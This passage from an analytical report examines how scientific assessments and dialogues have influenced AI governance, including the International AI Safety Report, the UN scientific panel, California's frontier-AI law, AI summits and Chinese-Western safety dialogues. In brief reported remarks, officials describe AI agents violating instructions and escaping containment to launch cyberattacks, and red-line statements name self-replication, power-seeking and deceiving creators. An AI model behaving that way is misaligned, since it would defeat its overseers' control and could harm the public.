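These results don't fit well with the idea that advice must reach a minimum level of credibility. If officials applied such a minimum, they should have given a large effect much less weight when it came from focus groups, but they gave it about as much weight as one from a randomized experiment. However, officials may judge credibility by the source instead of the method, as Cash and colleagues expected. Every table came from the same Harvard research group, so participants may have assumed that all the studies were good enough.

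The sample also has limits. Only 0.7% of the employees the researchers emailed took part, 72% of participants leaned Democratic, and 2.5% held elected office. They were choosing for an imaginary city, so a bad choice would have had no consequences for them.

Spohn and colleagues then used a language model to check what nearly 16,000 research documents report. About 88% described the method of evaluation, while roughly 30% gave costs and fewer than 12% discussed the political context. Officials thus get plenty of information about evaluation methods, which influenced them least. A scientific body may have good reasons to avoid political context, but costs and practical requirements are easier to include.

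Other work supports the finding about methods. Nakajima (2021) offered American state and local education officials a choice of studies and found no preference for experiments over observational research. The officials did prefer larger studies and ones from places like their own.

Policymakers can also give considerable weight to a local expert's recommendation. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked 172 policymakers and aid agency staff to choose between invented education programmes. Policymakers were willing to give up 5.4 points of extra school enrolment for a programme that a local expert recommended, slightly more than the typical effect of the cash-transfer programmes used for comparison. They were willing to give up 6.4 points for evidence from their own country.

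Both figures have standard errors of about 3 points, so the value of the expert's recommendation could be close to zero. Still, the preference for local evidence helps explain why developing countries wanted their own scientists on the IPCC. It also suggests that an international panel may benefit from having national experts present its findings in their own countries.

Surveys and interviews show what officials say they want from advisers. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, participants unanimously chose independent research agencies as the most effective and practical way to increase the use of evidence. They also supported joint workshops and advisory boards of legislators and university experts. They therefore wanted both independence and regular contact, similar to the arrangement where officials influence the questions and experts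 control the answers.

Officials may not seek such contact. Spohn and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Australian public servants in which over 90% searched the internet for research, but fewer than a third emailed or phoned academics about their work.

### Asking users about credibility, salience and legitimacy

Researchers have seldom asked an audience directly about the three attributes. White, Wutich and colleagues (2010) did so in *Credibility, salience, and legitimacy of boundary objects*, with 62 people who make decisions about water in central Arizona. The participants watched WaterSim, a computer model of the Phoenix region's water supply and demand, in a theatre with a 260-degree screen. They then wrote down their opinions, which the researchers sorted by attribute.

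The participants were fairly critical of the model's validity, relevance and possible bias. Their different perspectives also exposed trade-offs between these attributes. The study is useful because White and colleagues recorded opinions before they knew whether the model would succeed, which was not true of most of the case histories. But they did not study later decisions, so their results cannot show whether a low score on one attribute stops people from using a model. Some of the researchers also belonged to the centre that built the model.

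They describe one earlier study that followed the attributes over time. Girod and others (2009) used documents and expert interviews to assess three successive sets of IPCC emission scenarios, which describe how much greenhouse gas the world might emit. Credibility improved from one set to the next, salience declined, and the evidence on legitimacy was mixed. If that is right, experience can make a body's work more scientifically respectable but less useful to officials. However, the study covers only one product of one panel, and its scores depend on expert judgment.

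### Citations in policy documents

Citation studies track where government and think tank documents cite scientific papers. The largest recent one on American politics, *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025), covers about 49,000 congressional committee documents and 191,000 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The share citing at least one scientific paper rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020.

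Despite this growth, there is a partisan gap in citing science. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science about 196 more times in the next two-year Congress. This comparison follows the same committee over time, so differences between committees cannot explain the result.

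The two parties also cited different papers. Both parties had cited 31% of the papers with at least two citations in congressional documents, compared with about 59% expected if party made no difference. Differences in subject explain only part of this gap. Furnas and colleagues compared two think tank documents on the minimum wage, one from each side, and found that only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both. The left-leaning authors cited work on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning authors cited almost exclusively work on job losses.

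Trust may be part of the explanation. In a survey of about 3,500 officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and other political professionals, 61% of Democrats rated the US National Academies, founded more than 160 years ago, "very trustworthy" on public policy, compared with 23% of Republicans. Furnas and colleagues published the survey in April 2025, before the academies began their disputed study of greenhouse gases, so that dispute did not create the gap.

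In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that 6.7% of papers were cited by both parties, about half the share expected by chance. These papers were older and far more prominent in their fields than papers cited by only one party. Think tank documents that cited them received 37% more citations from other policy documents. Furnas and Wang warn that this is only a correlation, since better think tanks might both choose better papers and attract more readers.

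The overlap was relatively high in economics and health care, and especially low in computer science, at 20–25% of the expected rate. Scientific bodies that advise on computing may therefore find fewer studies that both parties already use.

### Why a citation may come after the decision

Some of these citations are probably symbolic. A congressional committee normally writes its report on a bill after voting to send it to the full chamber. By then its members have taken a position, and they have to defend it in the report. The minimum-wage documents look much as they would if each side had started with its conclusion and then searched for support.

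The person citing a paper may not be an official, because Furnas and colleagues counted hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements as committee documents. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so some of the change in citations when control of a committee changes could come from new witnesses rather than from legislators reading different research. Furnas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their data to separate strategic citations from ones that reflect real influence.

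Citation counts can also miss influence, for example when a minister acts on a private briefing that is never publicly cited. A draft bill from before a report came out would be better evidence of the report's effect than any number of later citations.

### What the experiments leave untested

The trials randomized a 45-minute session, a series of meetings and a two-hour course. The belief and choice experiments randomized single findings or short descriptions of programmes. None randomized how old a scientific body was, who belonged to it or who paid for it. These studies therefore provide good evidence that contact and presentation can matter, but little evidence on whether a convening gains standing by lasting longer or by staying independent of governments.

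Effects that develop over time are especially hard to study this way. Hjort and colleagues followed their municipalities for up to two years, whereas the 2 °C climate target took about twenty years to be adopted.

There are also too few national governments for a similar trial. Hjort and colleagues had adoption data from 1,465 municipalities, and their standard error was still 5.3 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it would be about 15 points in the same trial with 195 governments, and even an estimated effect of 25 points could be due to chance.

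A choice experiment would be more practical. Researchers could show officials the same finding but randomly vary the description of the panel behind it: whether it is new or old, whether governments or scientists chose its members, and whether its sponsor is public or private. This could test whether strength on one attribute makes up for weakness on another. The experiment would measure how officials react to a description of a panel, which may differ from how they treat a panel whose members they have known for years.

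## The record so far: AI assessments commissioned by governments

Governments first tried to create an IPCC for artificial intelligence in 2018, but ended up with a different kind of body. The two current international assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel, followed new proposals in 2023. Both have received a lot of official attention, but there is much less evidence that governments have used them to make decisions. An expert group in California, with a narrower task and a governor waiting for its answer, had a clearer effect on the law.

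### The panel that became a partnership

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. The United States was the only G7 country to oppose it. American officials argued that the panel would duplicate work at the OECD and could hold back innovation.

The founders dropped the word "panel" and in June 2020 launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) with 14 countries and the European Union. The United States had said the body would duplicate the OECD's work, but had joined by then, partly to present a democratic alternative to China's use of AI. Members had to share the values in the OECD's principles on AI, and China was not a member. GPAI's experts formed working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report, co-chaired the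 group on responsible AI. The groups ran separate projects and did not publish a regular assessment of what scientists knew. In July 2024 GPAI combined with the OECD's own AI programme and became part of the OECD.

GPAI had government members, respected experts and a secretariat at the OECD but, like the Global Biodiversity Assessment, it did not have a question that negotiators needed answered. The United States also had less reason to accept an AI panel in 2018 than a climate panel in 1986, because nobody was close to negotiating an AI treaty.

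### The proposals of 2023

The idea returned after ChatGPT made advanced AI a political subject. In July 2023, researchers from AI companies and universities, including Bengio, outlined four possible international institutions. One was a commission to build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The researchers warned that the commission would have little settled science to draw on and that its work might be politicized.

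That October, a group that included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. It would report regularly on what AI systems could do and what risks they posed, and leave policy to governments. Amodei and another co-author, Mustafa Suleyman, ran AI companies. Their support made the proposal more practical, because companies hold much of the evidence such a panel would need. It also gave critics a reason to be suspicious, because an assessment can help people who want to postpone regulation, as one helped the White House in 1986.

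The comparison with the IPCC was imperfect. Climate scientists publish most of the data the IPCC reviews, and the panel can take years over a report because the basic physics does not change. An AI assessment has to deal with unpublished evidence about products that may be obsolete by the time reviewers finish.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 agreed to support a report on the science of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) reports 100 contributing experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organizations. The second edition followed in February 2026.

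A small team writes each edition with the help of many advisers. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Specialists commented on early drafts, and a combined draft then went to the advisory panel's national and international nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues say the writers accepted comments "where appropriate". Their account of the process mentions no equivalent of an IPCC review editor.

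Readers therefore have to trust the writers' judgment, and the choice of contributors gives them one reason to. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such predictions. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for people with such different views to work on it.

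For the second edition, the team narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. They left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered, to other assessments such as the UN panel's. They also added more specific scenarios and forecasts, using new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

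An annual report still goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. Five months later the UN panel cited a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, half an hour would grow to between about 1.6 and four hours in a year. An official relying on the report just before the next edition could therefore underestimate this ability by a factor of between three and eight.

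The team began publishing shorter updates between editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not capture the pace of change. The first update appeared in October 2025, and the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November.

Rapid change may help the report's credibility in one respect. If users judge a body by how many of its findings hold up, they can start checking this report's findings within months. Its forecasts can also be checked fairly soon because they run to 2030, whereas the first climate assessments contained projections for the following century. But frequent checks will build trust only if the findings turn out to be right.

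The 2026 edition lost one important supporter, the United States. The US Department of Commerce was named on the first edition, but the US government declined to back the second after commenting on earlier drafts. Bengio confirmed the decision. The department did not explain it, so it is unclear whether the government objected to the content or to international agreements in general.

### The UN's scientific panel

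The UN created its panel through a slower, more formal process. Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body in October 2023, and in September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Member states accepted both that month in the Global Digital Compact, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025.

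The consensus had ended by the time the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. On the day of the decision, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

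The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* also records other governments' concerns about the panel. Ukraine objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, a request mostly about the fairness and rigour of the process. China asked for findings that developing countries could use, and wanted the members to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a core issue.

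The US complaint came before the panel had written anything, so a more careful report could not have prevented it. American scientists can take part without their government's support, as they can in the IPCC, and two of the panel's members are from the United States.

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, had expected the panel's first annual report that month, but the comprehensive version is now due in 2027. The members had three months, during which they met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They had little time for outside review and described the preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with other experts. They agreed broadly but not completely, and no member had to endorse every point.

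The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is growing. It gives much more space to unequal access than Bengio's other assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. By one estimate it cites, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most governments lack the expertise to assess the most advanced systems themselves. The report also lists gaps in its evidence, such as AI's effects on labour markets and whether existing governance measures work.

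### How the two differ from the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | WMO and UNEP, 1988 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Leadership | Chair elected by governments | Chair chosen by the UK government | Two co-chairs elected by the members |
| Experts | Hundreds of authors | More than 30 writers, over 100 contributors | 40 members |
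| Governments' part in the text | Approve the outline and every line of the summary | Nominate advisers who comment on a draft | None after appointing the members |
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and responses | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Time between main reports | Five to eight years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs on single topics |
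| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |
| US government's position | Stopped taking part in 2025 | Backed the first edition but not the second | Voted against appointing the members |

Governments have no power over the final wording of either AI assessment, an arrangement that Haas and Stevens would favour. This lets the writers publish quickly and protects them from the bargaining that removed whole figures from an IPCC summary. But no government has accepted either text, so negotiators can dispute a finding without contradicting their own governments. Officials also miss out on the weeks of argument with authors that, in Jean Ripert's view, taught many governments about climate change. The nominees on the report's advisory panel may learn something similar, but there are only about 30 of them.

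Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the UN panel will have to keep balancing political legitimacy and scientific credibility. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argued that scientific bodies lose authority when that balance fails.

### One scientist at the head of both

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so officials can recognize his reputation even if they cannot judge the science. Bert Bolin had a similar double role in climate science. A shared leader can also keep two bodies from duplicating work, and the report's team narrowed its subject partly to complement the UN panel.

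However, the overlap makes the two assessments less independent. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the report and also sit on the UN panel. The panel cites the report, and both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Their agreement on this point should therefore count for less than agreement between two groups that worked separately.

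Bengio is also an advocate. At the launch of the preliminary report, he said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa went further and called the risks to societies and "to our species" too high (United Nations, 2026). The report itself includes a commitment to weigh the evidence "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". In September Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks yet offered "no convincing technical solutions". *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* appears on his website with the message that the world must act now.

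A strong opinion does not disqualify a scientist from leading an assessment, and the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy also allows this. But journalists and ministers are more likely to remember a speech to the Security Council than a disclaimer about members' personal capacity. Anyone who distrusts Bengio's warnings now has a reason to distrust both assessments. The UN panel also has a separate problem with financial interests. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies.

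### Attendance and praise

Most evidence of the two assessments' reach concerns attention and access. An Australian government web page summarizes the 2026 report and names the Australians who contributed to it. The page shows that officials know of the report, but it mentions no decision based on it.

The UN panel had guaranteed access to governments, and more than 30 of its members were due to attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The panel's findings may well have been new to those countries, but the figure does not show what their delegates learned or did afterwards. A second session is planned for May 2027 in New York.

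Guterres has been the most enthusiastic user of the panel's work. When it published its preliminary report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, *'The science is here'*). On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit in Barbados, he called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks that would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop it within a year. He also cited a brief the panel had released the day before, which highlights the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages.

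The framework and the panel's findings both emphasize independent evaluation. But governments had discussed testing advanced models at Bletchley, before the panel existed, so this overlap doesn't show that the panel's report led to the framework. Guterres also mentioned recent cyberattacks and AI systems that had behaved in ways their developers did not anticipate. These events could have led him to make the same proposal without the report. He had helped create the panel and chosen its members, so his praise is weak evidence of what governments think of it.

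*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports a count by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, of 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The same caution applies to this increase, because AI itself changed enormously between those years and nobody has separated the panel's effect from that of the technology. Gill said countries could use the proposed framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it is neither a treaty nor regulation. If countries adopt it, researchers could look for the panel's influence in passages that match its reports and were missing from earlier drafts. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to continue pursuing the proposal.

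### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California offers a better test, because the legislature's plans are on record from both before and after the experts reported. In 2024 it passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to publish safety plans, undergo annual audits and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them if a model caused severe harm.

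Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of how people used them, and said that regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. He also asked three experts for help: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Cuéllar, who had co-written the 2023 proposal for an international panel. They led a working group that published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released its final report on 17 June.

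The group took no position on any particular bill. It mainly advised the state to require more openness from developers and find ways to check what they disclose. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a new bill by Wiener, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Measure | Vetoed bill, 2024 | Experts' report, June 2025 | Law, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
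| Published safety plans | Required | Recommended greater transparency about safety | Required of large developers |
| Developers' reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Recommended a reporting system | Usually within 15 days |
| Incident reports from the public | No provision | Considered voluntary reports from users | State must provide a channel |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
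| Checks by outsiders | Annual audits | Recommended, with legal protection for researchers | No audits, but large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not recommended | No |
| State lawsuits over severe harm | Yes | Not recommended | No, but fines for breaking the law's own rules |

The transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections all follow the experts' advice. But Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill had versions of all three, so their presence in the law does not prove that the report put them there. The report's most likely addition is the channel for the public, since the report discussed voluntary reporting and the vetoed bill had no such channel. The law also leaves out some of the report's advice, notably legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models. It defines a large developer partly by annual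 revenue of more than $500 million, although the group had been sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a company.

Successive drafts of the new bill provide stronger evidence. In early 2025 the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the measures on published safety plans and incident reports in July, a few weeks after the final report. This sequence suggests that the report at least made it possible to revive them, because the governor who had to sign the bill had asked for the advice. Lawmakers also praised the group's principles in the law's opening findings.

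California therefore met most of the conditions Weiss thought necessary for direct use of research. There was a definite decision to make, someone had the authority to make it, and the experts reported while the bill could still be changed. The report also served the political purpose she attributed to commissions. Newsom had vetoed a bill on the same subject a year earlier, and he could now sign one and point to respected experts who had considered the matter in between.

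Other events helped the report influence policy. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a federal budget bill a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, which might have made the effort pointless. Anthropic endorsed the new bill in September. Wiener had dropped the shutdown requirement and the lawsuits over severe harm, both of which AI companies had fought in 2024. The experts recommended neither measure, but the veto alone could explain why he left them out.

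The law may also have spread the group's ideas beyond California. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes a similar law in New York and significantly similar bills in seven other states. Legislators in those states could copy California's text without reading the experts' report.

The International AI Safety Report may also have influenced law indirectly, through California. The working group drew on the first edition for its account of AI risks, including the division into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Two of the group's main writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. Even so, an account of the risks is several steps away from a legal duty, and the international report had not recommended one.

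### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union established its scientific panel by law, in the AI Act of 2024, to support the enforcement of the act's rules on general-purpose AI. The European Commission, which enforces those rules through its AI Office, selects the panel's members, and it advertised 60 places in June 2025. Members must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone.

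The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the criteria for "systemic risk", a category that brings extra duties for the model's developer. The alert must set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also place a model in the systemic-risk category based on an alert.

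Neither international assessment can trigger a legal process in this way. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, though, so the panel has guaranteed access but no power to decide. The panel also depends on the Commission, which appoints its members and is its main audience. Guston would expect such a body to lose scientists' respect if it became too accommodating, for example by staying silent about a model the Commission did not want to investigate.

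Bengio had already chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Any resemblance between the code and the International AI Safety Report could therefore come from his work on both, even if officials never consulted the report. The scientific panel's influence should be easier to trace, because each alert has a date and any formal Commission response must come after it.

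## The record so far: AI summits, dialogues and research conferences

Scientists' findings about AI often reach governments through meetings. Since 2023, governments have held four international AI summits, and Chinese and Western scientists have held five unofficial dialogues. One researcher has proposed that the field's leading conference should advise governments too. The summits have attracted more governments over time but have moved away from safety. The dialogues have stayed focused on safety and gained access to Chinese officials, although Chinese policy had begun to change before the scientists first met.

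### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. That year the British and American governments founded institutes to test advanced models.

Signing the declaration does not prove that a government shares its concerns. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) notes that the declaration imposed no new requirements and that Chinese officials had another reason to sign, the fear of being excluded from international rule-making. But by October 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders were repeatedly praising the Bletchley summit, and Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control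 over AI.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the promise that outsiders could check most easily, because it had a deadline and required a public document. Leading AI companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society group's tracker, released after the deadline, which found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. These figures overstate the summit's effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks before Seoul.

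France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, moving the emphasis away from "safety". Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts speeches by two American vice presidents to show how political the summits are. In 2023, Kamala Harris said the US priority was to "consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole. At the Paris summit, J.D. Vance began, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

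India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first held in the Global South and had the widest support. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organizations signed its declaration. Three more countries joined within days, and ANI's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total at 91 nations, apparently counting the two organizations. The United States signed this time, as did China, Russia and Iran, according to MeriTalk.

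The New Delhi declaration was easy to sign because it contained no concrete commitments. It listed voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities. Secure and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, most of which concerned spreading the technology's benefits. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The American delegation used the summit to promote exports and reject global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

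The summits may have changed subject because of who joined. Before one of the international AI meetings in the summer of 2026, organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Summit organizers who want dozens more governments to attend therefore have reason to include access to AI. But the American position changed after an election, and that change would probably have affected a summit of any size. Attendance and the American position both changed between Seoul and New Delhi, so the record cannot show which mattered more.

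Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a declaration about the safety of advanced models. It has far fewer signatories than the New Delhi declaration, but its promises are more specific.

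The published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that Canada's government said others could still sign, which may explain the additional countries.

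Although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, the United States is missing from both lists, as are China, Google and Meta. The declaration therefore does not cover the two countries where most leading models come from or some of the most important developers.

Signatory developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to work towards a common framework for testing models and managing their risks.

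Several of these promises are loosely worded. For example, developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a new way to share information about incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, so anyone tracking the companies' progress, as was done after Seoul, would have no date on which to judge them.

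The declaration credits the Seoul commitments, the UN Security Council's September meeting on AI and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as part of the groundwork. At the Security Council meeting, Bengio had told members that AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. The declaration mentions neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN's scientific panel, though it may draw on both.

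Scientists had also been asking for more than the declaration offers. In October 2026, Reuters reported that around 400 researchers had jointly called for an international body to enforce safety standards. The Paris Call relies instead on national authorities and on an existing international network that makes test methods and results easier to compare.

### Five dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

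The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash in format. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first one. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* documents the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth:

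| Place and date | What the statement proposed |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance to keep advanced AI from posing unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines that AI developers should not cross |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | International agreements for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verifying them |
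| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safety evaluations and monitoring to deal with deceptive AI, and red lines that an international body could help verify |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Coordinated action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The organizers scheduled the first dialogue just before the Bletchley summit. At the second, 24 people signed a list of five red lines, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its creators. The World Economic Forum (2025) later proposed "behavioural red lines" and noted that the Beijing statement had explored a similar concept.

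Scientists also took their proposals directly to officials. In Beijing and Shanghai, they met senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice, a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined them on the second day. By the IDAIS organizers' own account, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, but the account does not cover what the officials did afterwards.

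None of the five dialogues took place in the United States. Many American scientists attended, as did researchers from Anthropic, but the organizers report no meeting with senior American officials like the ones in China. The dialogues most need the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments, but their access to the Chinese government is much better documented.

### Traces in Chinese policy

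The ITU credits unofficial dialogues, including the Ditchley and Beijing meetings, with informing later official negotiations, but the order of events supports a weaker claim, at least for China.

In September 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xue, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, later signed several of the dialogues' statements. President Xi Jinping used similar words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. The first dialogue took place on the eve of that summit, so it cannot explain Xi's wording. But the same people could have influenced both the dialogues and Xi's wording. Xue and Yao had been discussing these risks in China for some time, and Sheehan argues that senior academics there have a stronger voice in policy than their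 American counterparts because they sit on government advisory bodies.

In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of influential Chinese policy advisers published a report called "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". Two months later, scientists at the Venice dialogue declared AI safety a "global public good" in a joint statement. Chinese advisers were already using the phrase, so the dialogue may have spread a Chinese idea abroad instead of bringing a Western one to China.

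The Beijing dialogue more plausibly influenced a company. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the red lines in March 2024. In May, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. The dialogue may have encouraged Zhang, but a company that wants customers and partners abroad also has commercial reasons to make the same promise as its foreign competitors.

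In July 2024, four months after the Beijing dialogue, the Chinese Communist Party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a major policy document. The call appeared alongside public safety threats such as contaminated food and biological hazards, which suggests that leaders were thinking about more than political content online. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official commentaries on the document were inconsistent about which risks the party meant. Sheehan presents the dialogues as part of a shift that began around 2020 and does not claim they caused the decision.

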